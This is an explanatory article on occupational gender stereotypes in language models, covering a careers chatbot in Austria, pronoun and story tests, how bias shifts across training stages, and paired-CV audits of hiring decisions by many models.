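# Occupational gender stereotypes in language models used for hiring, education and decision support

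## What are occupational gender stereotypes in language models, and why might they matter?

An occupational gender stereotype is a belief or learned association that a job belongs to or suits one gender, such as the belief that nurses are women or that electricians are men. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn such associations from their training text. People now use these models to write CVs, sort job applications and get careers advice, so researchers want to know whether the associations affect the women and men involved.

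An early public example is the Berufsinfomat, a careers chatbot running on ChatGPT that Austria's public employment service, AMS, launched at the start of 2024. The sociologist Prietl (2024), in *Hat Künstliche Intelligenz ein Geschlecht?*, recounts what it suggested for a fictional woman and a fictional man, both aged 25 and holding the Matura, the Austrian school-leaving certificate. The suggestions included health care and creative trades for the woman, and technical and commercial work for the man.

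Thomas Mader, a head of careers information at AMS, explained in a June 2026 interview how this happened. The agency had set the chatbot up to answer mainly from its own databases of occupations and courses, but could not completely stop the underlying model from drawing on its general knowledge, which included stereotyped ideas about jobs. Staff now review the content every month and go through negative feedback by hand. The chatbot is still running, and the OECD's *Berufsinfomat* (2025), an entry in a register of government AI projects, lists changes to reduce gender bias among the chatbot's few major updates.

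Two answers are not enough to conclude much, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. In *Position* (2026), a model from the French company Mistral had to decide which of two people, Philippe and Elena, was the manager and which was the assistant. With no helpful context and the randomness turned down, the model made Elena the manager in 14% of 50 runs and Philippe in 4%, and was ambiguous in the rest. With the randomness turned up, it made each of them the manager in 14% of runs. Someone who saw only one run could have reported a bias in either direction.

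A more careful version of the Austrian comparison had different results. In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave 24 invented profiles of Italian graduates to OpenAI's GPT-5. Half were women and half men, balanced for age, experience and field. The researchers asked the model three times per profile to suggest a suitable job. The jobs and industries did not differ significantly by gender, but the adjectives used to describe the candidates did. The model applied relational and emotional words such as "empathetic" to women 27 times and to men 11 times, and leadership words such as "influential" to men 25 times and to women 13 times. The result for jobs is some evidence against a gender gap, but 72 answers are too few to rule out a modest one.

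### How a model comes to link jobs with gender

A language model is essentially a very large formula for predicting the next word. Developers run it over a huge amount of text, compare each prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjust the formula's numbers to make that word slightly more probable. If "she" follows "nurse" more often than "he" does in the text, this training makes "she" more probable after "nurse", even though nobody wrote a rule that nurses are women. Prietl points out that chatbots will keep linking women with care work as long as the texts do, unless developers deliberately intervene.

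The result is easiest to see in a base model, which has had only this first round of training. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) gave one such model, Apertus-8B, the opening "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a". After names like Lisa and Barbara, "nurse" and "teacher" were among the most likely continuations, at roughly 18% and 16%. After names like Robert and Charles, the model leaned towards "professional", which led to jobs such as soccer player. The pattern has exceptions, such as "lawyer", which leaned towards the women's names by about 60 to 40.

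Post-training follows this first training. In it, developers tune the model to follow instructions and meet people's preferences. This can teach a model to reject open sexism while leaving the association in place. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found this pattern in GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people. But when it had to divide two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, between a married couple named Julia and Ben, it tended to give Julia the wedding workshop.

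An occupational gender stereotype in a language model is a role attribution in which the model gives a person a job because of their gender, or a gender because of their job. This can happen without anyone mentioning gender. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us* describes an example from OpenAI's own research in which ChatGPT interpreted the abbreviation "ECE" as early childhood education for a user called Ashley, and as electrical and computer engineering for one called Anthony.

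### Word embeddings and the Amazon tool

Researchers were measuring these associations well before chatbots existed, using word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. To measure an occupation's gender association, researchers take its average similarity to words like "she" and "woman" and subtract its average similarity to words like "he" and "man". A positive score means the occupation is closer to the female words.

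Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2016 that word embeddings built from news text completed analogies in stereotyped ways, such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". They also proposed a way to subtract the gender component. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found that embeddings contained many of the associations psychologists find in people, and that an occupation word's gender association closely tracked the real share of women in that occupation. Garg and colleagues extended the comparison across a century of American text in 2018 and found that the embeddings shifted as women moved into new jobs. Embeddings therefore partly reflect who does which jobs. These papers still influence the field. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, took their list of occupations from two of them. But embeddings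 don't recommend or reject anyone on their own, so the early studies could not show what happens when a system is given a task.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which scored job applications, made headlines in 2018 for preferring those from men. The usual explanation, which Prietl repeats as an assumption, is that most of the successful applications in its training data came from men because most people in the technology industry were men. On this account, the tool correctly detected that pattern and applied it to new applicants. The case doesn't prove what language models will do in hiring, though people often cite it as proof. Amazon's system was not a language model of today's kind, and its bias apparently came from one industry's hiring record, while a chatbot's comes from text in general.

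### Segregation, pay and two kinds of harm

Occupational segregation, the uneven spread of women and men across jobs, remains large. In Austria, just under 60% of employed women work in so-called women's jobs, according to the research project DigiTyps (2022). Jobs held mostly by women often pay differently from those held mostly by men. According to American earnings figures in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), the median software developer earns $126,647 and the median registered nurse $78,932, so nudging someone from one career towards the other could change their pay by more than $47,000 a year. Men usually earn more within a job as well. Female nurses earn 8.6% less than male nurses, and the gap is 10.5% for software developers and 18.6% for accountants. Women earn more than men in a few occupations, including paralegals and dietitians.

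Segregation and unequal pay are forms of structural inequality, meaning lasting group differences in opportunity that institutions and habits produce together, without any one person deciding on them. Penalties for career breaks can produce such differences. Onrec's *AI CV screening risks keeping women out of the workplace* (2026), a recruitment trade article, notes that women take more breaks than men and cites a finding that applicants with a gap in their CV are 45% less likely to get an interview. A screening tool that marked down every gap by the same amount would treat a man and a woman with identical CVs the same way, but it would still screen out more women, even if nobody at the company was biased against them.

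In *When AI Met Gender*, a report from King's College London, Seo and Chung argue that AI will probably deepen gender inequality unless someone intervenes, because it is entering a labour market that already undervalues work done mostly by women and leaves women with more of the unpaid care. Stereotyped outputs are one way they say this could happen, but much of their argument concerns automation and would hold even if every model were free of stereotypes.

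Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system gives a group less of something, such as interviews, pay or places on a course. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a harmful way, whether or not any decision follows. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) gives an example of representational harm from India. When models invented names for doctors, women's names were rare among orthopaedic surgeons but made up most of the names for obstetricians and gynaecologists. No real surgeon lost anything as a result, but the paper warns about employers pasting such invented examples into recruitment material and training courses.

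*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested four models with 80,000 queries, and all four recommended higher salary targets to candidates with men's names than to equally qualified candidates with women's names. A lower target costs a woman money only if she follows it and the employer would have paid more.

Onrec reports that CV-Library, a British job board, surveyed nearly 500 recruiters. Of these, 83% said they use AI to make hiring faster or more efficient, but only 21% said they use it to screen CVs. The 21% figure matters more here because screening is the stage where a tool can remove an applicant. These are not official statistics, and "AI" in such surveys may include software that contains no language model.

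Evidence of use in education and careers guidance comes more from individual examples than from usage figures. Anyone can open the Berufsinfomat from the AMS website, and AMS also intended it for staff preparing advice sessions in its careers centres. People also use chatbots privately, which surveys of recruiters would not cover. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) mentions drafting a CV as an ordinary use of ChatGPT.

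### From association to inequality

The argument that stereotypes in language models worsen inequality at work is really a chain of separate claims:

1. Models hold the associations.
2. The associations alter what models produce in real tasks.
3. People, or other software, act on the outputs.
4. The effects add up across employers and over time instead of cancelling out.
5. The outputs also shape beliefs about who belongs in which job.

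Each of these can be false even if the others are true, and people regularly present good evidence for one as if it supported all of them.

The best-supported claim is that language models associate certain jobs with men or women. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) had each of twelve models invent thousands of people and found gendered job patterns common to all twelve, although their severity varied a good deal.

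It is much less safe to infer from this how a model will treat a real application. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports that what a model associates with a name does not reliably predict how it will decide. The direction of any bias can also be unexpected. Gadhia and colleagues cite JobFair, a 2024 benchmark in which commercial models ranking CVs consistently favoured women across several industries. The effect may also be small in everyday use. OpenAI compared ChatGPT's answers to users with different names and reported, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT is judging you based on your name*, that under 1% of the name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the study covered everyday requests, including entertainment tips, so an employer can learn little from it about a screening tool,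 where every answer affects someone's job prospects.

Then someone has to act on the output. A job seeker may ignore a silly suggestion. The OECD's *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (2024), an incident record with a machine-written summary, counts the harm in the Berufsinfomat case as already done because users received prejudiced guidance that could affect their careers. It doesn't identify anyone whose career the guidance did affect. Where software discards low-scoring CVs automatically, however, no reader can overrule it.

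Averaging a model's gender bias across jobs can hide stereotypes about particular jobs. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) had a model score more than 14,000 synthetic Mexican CVs, then score them again with each candidate's name and stated gender switched. Women scored higher when relabelled as men for jobs like truck driving, and men scored higher when relabelled as women for nursing and primary teaching. These gains and losses could average out to nearly zero across all jobs, even though they steer both women and men towards jobs their gender already tends to do.

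Scale also matters, because an applicant whom a widely used model undervalues may get the same low score everywhere. If recruiters each err in different ways, an applicant whom one undervalues has a fair chance with the next. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) also describes a feedback loop, in which biased output becomes training data for later models. The loop is plausible, but its strength would have to be measured.

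Stereotypes in model output might also shape people's beliefs, even if every hiring tool were fair. For example, a student who reads enough AI-written stories about male engineers might conclude that engineering is for men. The Gender Equity Policy Institute thinks bias in AI output is harder to spot because the output seems objective. But people meet the same stereotypes at home and at school from early childhood, so it is not obvious how much a chatbot adds.

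### Three meanings of "biased"

Studies also disagree because they define "biased" differently. One standard is equal treatment of equal individuals, which means that changing only a person's gender should not change the output. In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023) applied a version of this standard by asking ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA to suggest jobs for a friend who had just been laid off, varying the friend's pronoun. By their definition, a fair model would offer women and men about the same distribution of jobs. A second standard is the labour-statistics baseline, the actual share of women in an occupation, which Gadhia and colleagues take from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The third is equal representation, meaning as many women as men in each job.

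Nursing shows how these standards differ. The table gives what each standard would require in three tasks, assuming that nine in ten nurses are women, roughly the American share.

| Task | Equal treatment | Labour-statistics baseline | Equal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 20 stories about a nurse of unstated gender | No requirement | 18 women, 2 men | 10 women, 10 men |
| Suggest nursing to 20 people out of 100 women and 100 men with matching profiles | 10 women, 10 men | 18 women, 2 men | 10 women, 10 men |
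| Shortlist 20 of 100 equally qualified applicants, 90 of them women | 18 women, 2 men | 18 women, 2 men | 10 women, 10 men |

A careers chatbot that matched the baseline would have to suggest nursing to women nine times as often as to men with the same profile, which is what people objected to in Austria. In the shortlisting task, equal treatment reproduces the baseline without anyone aiming for it, while equal representation would mean taking every male applicant and only one woman in nine. Which of these standards a model should meet is a moral question.

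The choice of standard can reverse the judgement of a single result. Gadhia and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, implied a higher share of women than labour statistics show in nearly all of 84 occupations. That is a skew towards women relative to the statistics, but in a job that men dominate it may bring the model closer to equal representation. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote career essays under a neutral prompt. It did not distinguish between female and male subjects, so it met the standard of equal treatment, but it did so by defaulting to stereotypically male jobs for both.

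## Which jobs do models give to women and men, and where does the pattern come from?

Researchers test role attribution either by naming a job and seeing which gender the model gives the worker, or by naming a person and seeing which job the model gives them. In some tests models exaggerate how male software development is, while in others they invent a workforce made up mostly of women. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from differences between the tasks, and from whether researchers count women across all jobs or look at which jobs women get.

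### Pronoun tests

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave four models sentences like "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", where "she" could be either person, and asked who was late. The researchers wrote 15 sentences, swapped the jobs and pronouns to make 60, and gave each one to every model three times. On average, the models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". The models mentioned that the sentence was ambiguous only 5% of the time.

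The models' explanations did little to explain their choices. In a sentence about a teaching assistant and a professor, one model matched "he" to the professor and "she" to the teaching assistant, and both times it gave the reason that a pronoun refers to the closest noun. When the sentences included names, as in "Mary, the doctor", the models matched the pronoun to the right person at least 97% of the time. This kind of test therefore measures a model's assumptions when information is missing, and can't show how the model would treat Mary when the text says she is a doctor.

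The same paper is an early source for the claim that models exaggerate real gender differences across jobs. Kotek and colleagues compared the models' choices with US labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. For "he", the choices correlated more strongly with the ratings (0.67) than with the statistics (0.50). For "she", the two correlations were nearly equal (0.49 and 0.46), but the models gave women stereotypically female jobs even more often than the comparison predicted, and stereotypically male jobs less often.

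A test that demands a single answer almost inevitably exaggerates the gender imbalance in an occupation. Women make up 87.3% of registered nurses in the US, according to the 2025 labour statistics quoted in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). The best guess for any one unknown nurse is therefore "woman", but making that guess for every nurse leaves out all the men. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) found this kind of exaggeration when models had to predict the gender of workers in 14 American occupations. Women are 21% of software developers, but the models made them women 8% of the time, and two ordinary kinds of further tuning lowered that to 2% and 0%. The paper's explanation is that standard preference training pushes a model towards one best response, so the model is poor at reproducing a mixture of women and men.

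Pronoun completion is a looser version of the test. The researcher supplies a phrase such as "My friend is a doctor", lets the model continue, and counts the pronouns. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, did this with 22 models and 80 jobs, half dominated by men and half by women. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. Meta's LLaMA 4 also mostly used "she", while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 3 used "he" and "she" fairly evenly. No model produced newer pronouns such as "xe" unless the prompt already contained them.

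Shan and colleagues interpret the heavy use of "she" as overcorrection by developers, which is plausible, but they could not see how companies had trained these models. The percentages also average over all 80 jobs, so opposite stereotypes about different jobs could cancel out, as they could in the Mexican CV study. The index includes a score calculated job by job, which avoids this problem, but a model gets the best score only if it uses all the counted pronouns equally, including the rare ones. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model stereotypes women or men.

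### Stories and invented people

Asking for a story gives the model more freedom and makes the purpose of the test less obvious. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (*More Women, Same Stereotypes*, 2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a worker in each of 106 jobs, 75 times per job, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women made up roughly 65% to more than 80% of the characters, depending on the model. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 of the jobs and men in only 5. Many of the models even made most lawyers women.

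But the order of jobs from most male to most female in the models' stories still resembled the order in US labour statistics and in human ratings published in 2003. All ten models were closer to the ratings than to the statistics. Chen and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which checks whether two rankings put each pair of jobs in the same order. GPT-4o mini scored 0.67 against the ratings and 0.59 against the statistics, which means agreement on about 84% and 80% of pairs.

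That difference may not mean much, because the statistics use broader categories than the ratings. For example, they group writers and authors into one occupation, which makes the ranking less precise.

Stories like these are relevant to representational harm because people read them, but they are weaker evidence of what a model would tell a real woman choosing a career. A better test is to describe a person and see which jobs the model suggests, as Salinas and colleagues did with prompts about a laid-off friend.

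For *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Brignac and colleagues had four models invent profiles of people, including their occupations, from little more than a name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, made 95.2% of the people with men's names engineers, but only 22.2% of those with women's. The other women were mostly teachers and executives. With 500 profiles per gender, the gap is too large to be due to chance. When the prompt stated the person's gender, the model made all the men and 80% of the women engineers, which narrowed the gap from 73 percentage points to 20.

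The other three models behaved differently. GPT-4o mini most often assigned graphic designer to both men's and women's names, but it assigned social worker to 33% of the women and only 13.8% of the men. Stating the gender didn't reliably reduce stereotyping either. When gender was stated, Meta's Llama 3.1 most often made men software engineers and women teachers, while Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, most often made women chief executives.

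The 95.2% figure describes the characters a model tends to generate more than how it represents the labour market. These models generated some very unusual populations, such as GPT-4o mini's, in which 93% of the people with men's names were gay or bisexual. The engineer result also looks quite different when measured as the share of engineers who were women. That share was about 19% among the engineers Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated from gendered names, close to women's real share of American software developers, so a researcher who looked only at the engineers' gender might have called the model realistic.

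Results from one test don't carry over well to another. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, gave seven models three short tests, including pronoun questions like those above, and three more realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners. The least biased model on the short tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the least biased in the writing tasks. Results on one writing task mostly didn't predict results on another either. With only seven models, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, also got inconsistent results from multiple-choice questions and story writing.

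Even the models' tendency to write about women depends on the task. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that eight models skewed towards men when they wrote media content in local languages. The paper attributes the conflict with Chen and colleagues' findings to its prompts, which specified a role, a nationality and a language, and to different ways of detecting a character's gender.

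### One model at four points in its training

Tests of finished models can't show when in training a pattern appears. Most companies publish neither their training text nor the intermediate versions of their models. The Allen Institute for AI published both for OLMo 3, so Gadhia and colleagues could test the same model, a fairly small one, at four checkpoints, meaning saved copies from different points in training:

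1. The base model, before any post-training.
2. The model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from about 2.1 million examples of requests and replies.
3. The model after direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of replies to favour the better one.
4. The model after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

The researchers chose 15 jobs, from carpenter to secretary, and asked each checkpoint for short narratives about people who did or did not have a university degree. They stated the person's gender in half the prompts, and in the rest they left it out and told the model to fill in missing details. With four settings for randomness, this produced 19,200 narratives, 9,600 of each kind. A second language model then labelled the person's gender in each narrative. It was right 90.5% of the time on the narratives where the researchers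 knew the gender.

When the prompt didn't specify gender, post-training made the model more likely to write about a woman. Compared with the base model, the odds of this were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning, 2.77 times as high after preference optimisation and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning.

An odds ratio of 3.14 multiplies the odds that a character is a woman by 3.14, not the number of women. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the base model makes an artist a woman in half its stories, the odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying by 3.14 gives odds of 3.14 to 1, so the artist is a woman in 3.14 of every 4.14 stories, or 76%. The table extends this example to other jobs using the study's odds ratios for each occupation. Its percentages are illustrative because they rest on the assumed 50% for artists.

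| Job | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 89% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Artist | 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| Programmer | 12% | 24% | 28% | 31% |
| Carpenter | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Gadhia and colleagues compared the narratives with US labour statistics. The model wrote about women more often than their real share of the workforce in all but the most heavily male jobs, and the difference grew with each stage of post-training. The same odds ratio adds 26 percentage points for artists and about one for carpenters, which helps explain the exception. The job had a far larger effect than the training stage. In the narratives, the odds that a secretary was a woman were more than a thousand times the odds for a carpenter.

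The evidence is stronger for the first jump than for the later ones. The 95% confidence intervals for the three stages overlap a lot (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62), so the steady rise after fine-tuning could partly be noise. Some of the first jump might come from the wording of the prompts. A base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the beginning of a narrative to continue, while the later checkpoints got a direct request. The choice of jobs could also exaggerate the difference from labour statistics, because the researchers deliberately included some mostly male jobs that the base model tended to give to women. But the base model's skew towards women across a much wider set of jobs, described earlier, suggests that this choice isn't the whole explanation.

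For narratives with a stated gender, Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the content varied between stories written from the same prompt. In stories about men, variety rose by 0.99 standard deviations after fine-tuning and was still 0.84 above the base model at the end of post-training. In stories about women, it rose by only 0.27 after fine-tuning and was not significantly different from the base model at the two later checkpoints. The base model's stories about women were more varied than its stories about men, but post-training reversed this by adding variety to the stories about men.

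The narratives about women were less varied than those about men, and repeating the same few storylines about a group is one form of stereotyping. This difference largely disappeared when the model chose the gender itself. Post-training made the narratives less positive for both genders, but the drop was smaller for women.

### Tracing the pattern to the training text

If models learn these associations from their training text, the same pattern should appear in that text. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, checked this for an earlier OLMo model and its training collection, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women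 were less represented in the text than in the American workforce.

The researchers then generated more than three million responses to prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...". The gender pattern in the base model's responses correlated strongly with the pattern in Dolma, although the model under-represented women slightly more than the text did. This is good evidence that the associations come from the training text. The counting method is crude, though, because it counts a sentence in which a woman phones a plumber towards female plumbers.

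Post-training also changed the earlier OLMo. The fine-tuned version was more balanced, and the version that also had preference training over-represented women in most jobs. Yet the fine-tuning data were still skewed towards men, by 61% to 39%. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the model shifted because these data were more balanced than Dolma. In the preference data, the answers marked as better were also less skewed towards men than the rejected ones. That could explain a move towards balance, but it is harder to see how male-leaning data alone would make a model write mostly about women.

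OLMo 3 presents the same puzzle. Its fine-tuning data contain about 2.41 million female words, such as "she" and "mother", which is 7.7% more than the 2.24 million male words. A model that copied this ratio would choose women about 52% of the time, which is far from enough to more than double the odds. Most of the 15 jobs also appear more often in connection with men in the data, which should have made the model choose men more often.

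This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model produced more women because it saw more female words, but the fine-tuning data could still be part of the cause. Gadhia and colleagues classified the users' requests to find out which gender the data linked with each job, but fine-tuning normally teaches a model to reproduce the replies. If the replies contained many stories about female scientists and engineers, that check would have missed them. A few examples that closely resemble the test could also affect the model more than millions of pronouns in unrelated text.

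Preference training doesn't offer a simple explanation either. Many developers use reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 of them. On one test, six leaned towards men, four leaned towards women and six showed no clear lean, so there is no sign of a general push towards women. On another test, 12 of the 16 preferred stereotypical continuations and none preferred the opposite. In OLMo 3, most of the shift towards women had happened before preference training began.

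The evidence that base models favour men and post-training corrects them is also mixed. Chen and colleagues based that argument partly on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from before modern post-training, which made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from newer models in size and training text. The base version of the earlier OLMo under-represented women, but the base version of OLMo 3 did not. These two OLMo results come from studies that used different prompts, so they may not show a real difference between the models. The difference could also reflect newer training text, some of which earlier chatbots may have written, but neither study tested that.

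### More women in the same order

Post-training seems to change the overall share of women most. That share rose in both OLMo models, but the jobs most associated with men remained the least likely to go to a woman. Thaler and colleagues found that women's share rose less in traditionally male jobs than elsewhere, and Chen and colleagues found the same ranking in ten finished models. Similarly, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning generally raised the level of expertise in models' writing but left the order of demographic groups largely unchanged.

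People can therefore reasonably disagree about whether a model has improved. A higher share of women is progress for those concerned that women are missing from stories about scientists and programmers, though it may even go too far. But a model that raises women's share of programmers from 12% to 31% while making nearly every secretary a woman still treats some jobs as women's work and others as men's. A change in stories also doesn't establish that hiring decisions have changed.

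Users can't easily fix this with a better prompt. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* tested adding instructions to use balanced representation, to match the real demographics of the job, or not to default to a male protagonist. Asking models to match real demographics avoided producing too many women, but it did not reliably bring the gender of their characters closer to the real pattern across jobs.

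## Do models favour men or women when they screen applicants?

Most chat models released since 2024 slightly favour women when they screen CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender. Some show no measurable gap, and some older or smaller models favour men. When a model judges applicants one at a time, the gap is often under one percentage point. It tends to be larger when the model chooses between two similar candidates.

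### How a paired-CV audit works

Most of this evidence comes from paired-CV audits, which submit CVs that differ only in the gender they signal and compare the outcomes. Economists developed the method to study discrimination by human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and the CVs with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model by sending it the CVs.

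Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 13 models for gender bias this way. Their audit had six steps:

1. They collected about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs in the US, with a mix of employers that matched an earlier study of discrimination at Fortune 500 companies.
2. For each posting, they invented four sets of applicants. Everyone in a set had the same education, employment history and age.
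3. They signalled gender only through the name. Each set had a man and a woman with typically Black names, and a man and a woman with typically white names. This gave 48,048 pairs of one man and one woman.
4. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and showed it the posting with one applicant at a time.
5. The model answered "yes" or "no" to advancing the applicant to a phone interview.
6. They calculated the callback gap, which is the percentage of men advanced minus the percentage of women advanced.

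If a model advances 48% of the men and 46% of the women, the callback gap is +2 percentage points. A negative gap means the model advanced a larger share of the women.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores every pair in which both applicants got the same answer. If the model advances both or rejects both, gender made no difference to the outcome. Only the split pairs can reveal a preference. Call the number of pairs in which only the man advanced b, and the number in which only the woman advanced c. If gender didn't matter, each split pair would be like a coin toss, and b and c would be about equal. The test statistic is:

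(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If gender made no difference, a value above 3.84 would turn up less than 5% of the time. The table shows the test results for two imaginary models that each assess 1,000 pairs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both advance | 440 | 270 |
| Only the man advances (b) | 40 | 210 |
| Only the woman advances (c) | 20 | 190 |
| Neither advances | 500 | 330 |
| Callback gap | +2 points | +2 points |
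| McNemar statistic | 6.0 | 0.9 |

Both models advance 48% of the men and 46% of the women, but only model A's gap is good evidence of bias. Its 40 to 20 split in favour of men would rarely happen by chance, while the other model's 210 to 190 split often would.

### Thirteen models in the same audit

Only one of the 13 models in the audit, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, significantly favoured men. It was also the only model from 2023. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, and the other two showed no significant gap.

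| Model | Share of applicants advanced | Only the man advanced | Only the woman advanced | Callback gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 1,750 | 827 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | 1,738 | 1,684 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 1,873 | 1,886 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 499 | 586 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 819 | 1,016 | −0.41 |
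| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 834 | 1,087 | −0.53 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | 1,200 | 1,502 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 1,208 | 1,531 | −0.67 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 45% | 1,681 | 2,008 | −0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 3,097 | 3,503 | −0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 597 | 1,484 | −1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46% | 1,991 | 3,008 | −2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,137 | 3,926 | −5.80 |

GPT-3.5-turbo's McNemar statistic is about 330, so chance is not a plausible explanation for its gap. But it treated the man and the woman alike in about 95% of pairs. It also advanced 91% of all applicants, so it did little screening. Of the gaps in the other direction, Gemma's is the least certain, because it stops being significant once Gao and colleagues correct for the number of models they tested.

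The same percentage-point gap between men and women matters more when a model advances few applicants. Claude 3 Haiku advanced a quarter of applicants with a gap of 5.8 points, so it advanced roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the men. A man was therefore about a fifth less likely to get an interview than a woman with the same CV.

Gao and colleagues suggest that, across generations of models, post-training first turned a preference for men into one for women, and has since brought some models back towards neutrality. The four models from 2026 fit this, since all their gaps are under 0.7 points. But the claim that older models favoured men depends on a single model, and the researchers saw only outputs, so they couldn't check what had changed in training. As indirect evidence, they note that models that favoured Black applicants also tended to favour women. A general effort to avoid discrimination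 in post-training could produce both.

The audit covers a narrow kind of screening. All the jobs were entry-level, with words like "assistant" or "coordinator" in their titles. The model saw the employer, job title, location and date, but no description of the work. It had to answer in one word, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models. An employer's tool might use a full job description and let the model reason before answering, and either could change the gap. The paper compares models with human employers only on race, so it doesn't show whether replacing a recruiter with one of these models would help or harm women.

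### Scoring applicants and choosing between them

In other studies, models give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which An, Huang, Lin and Tai had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100. They assigned experience, education and skills at random, so that women and men were equally qualified on average. All five models scored women higher than men, with a difference of about 0.45 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

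The average for men combines different results for white and Black men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men and white women 0.22 points higher, but Black men 0.30 points lower. An and colleagues also estimated that if an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80 (about 35% of applicants), the bias would raise the chances of advancing by 1.7 percentage points for Black women and 1.4 for white women, and lower them by 1.4 for Black men. A fraction of a point can have this effect if many applicants score close to the cut-off.

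In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo asked seven models directly whether they would hire someone. They used 120 real, anonymised CVs from a range of industries and changed the names or pronouns. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with identical CVs. This is a relative difference, so if a model hired 50 out of 100 men, it would hire about 57 out of 100 women. Most of the models still offered women lower pay. The paper grew out of a 2024 thesis and tested models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, so it adds little evidence about current ones.

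The gap was much larger when models had to choose between two people. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He covered 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each, and showed each pair of CVs twice, swapping the names the second time. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 significantly favoured women.

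A model that judged only the CVs would choose the same CV both times, and so choose the woman once and the man once. The 56.9% figure means that, out of every 100 pairs, the woman won both times in about 14 more pairs than the man did. When the same models scored the CVs one at a time, however, women's advantage was a negligible 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model's gap was significant. A model choosing between two CVs cannot declare a tie, so even a slight preference can decide the result.

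### Position bias

The order of the CVs had a larger effect than gender. The 22 models Rozado tested chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. This is position bias, a tendency to prefer an option because of its place in the prompt. One of the models favoured the second candidate instead.

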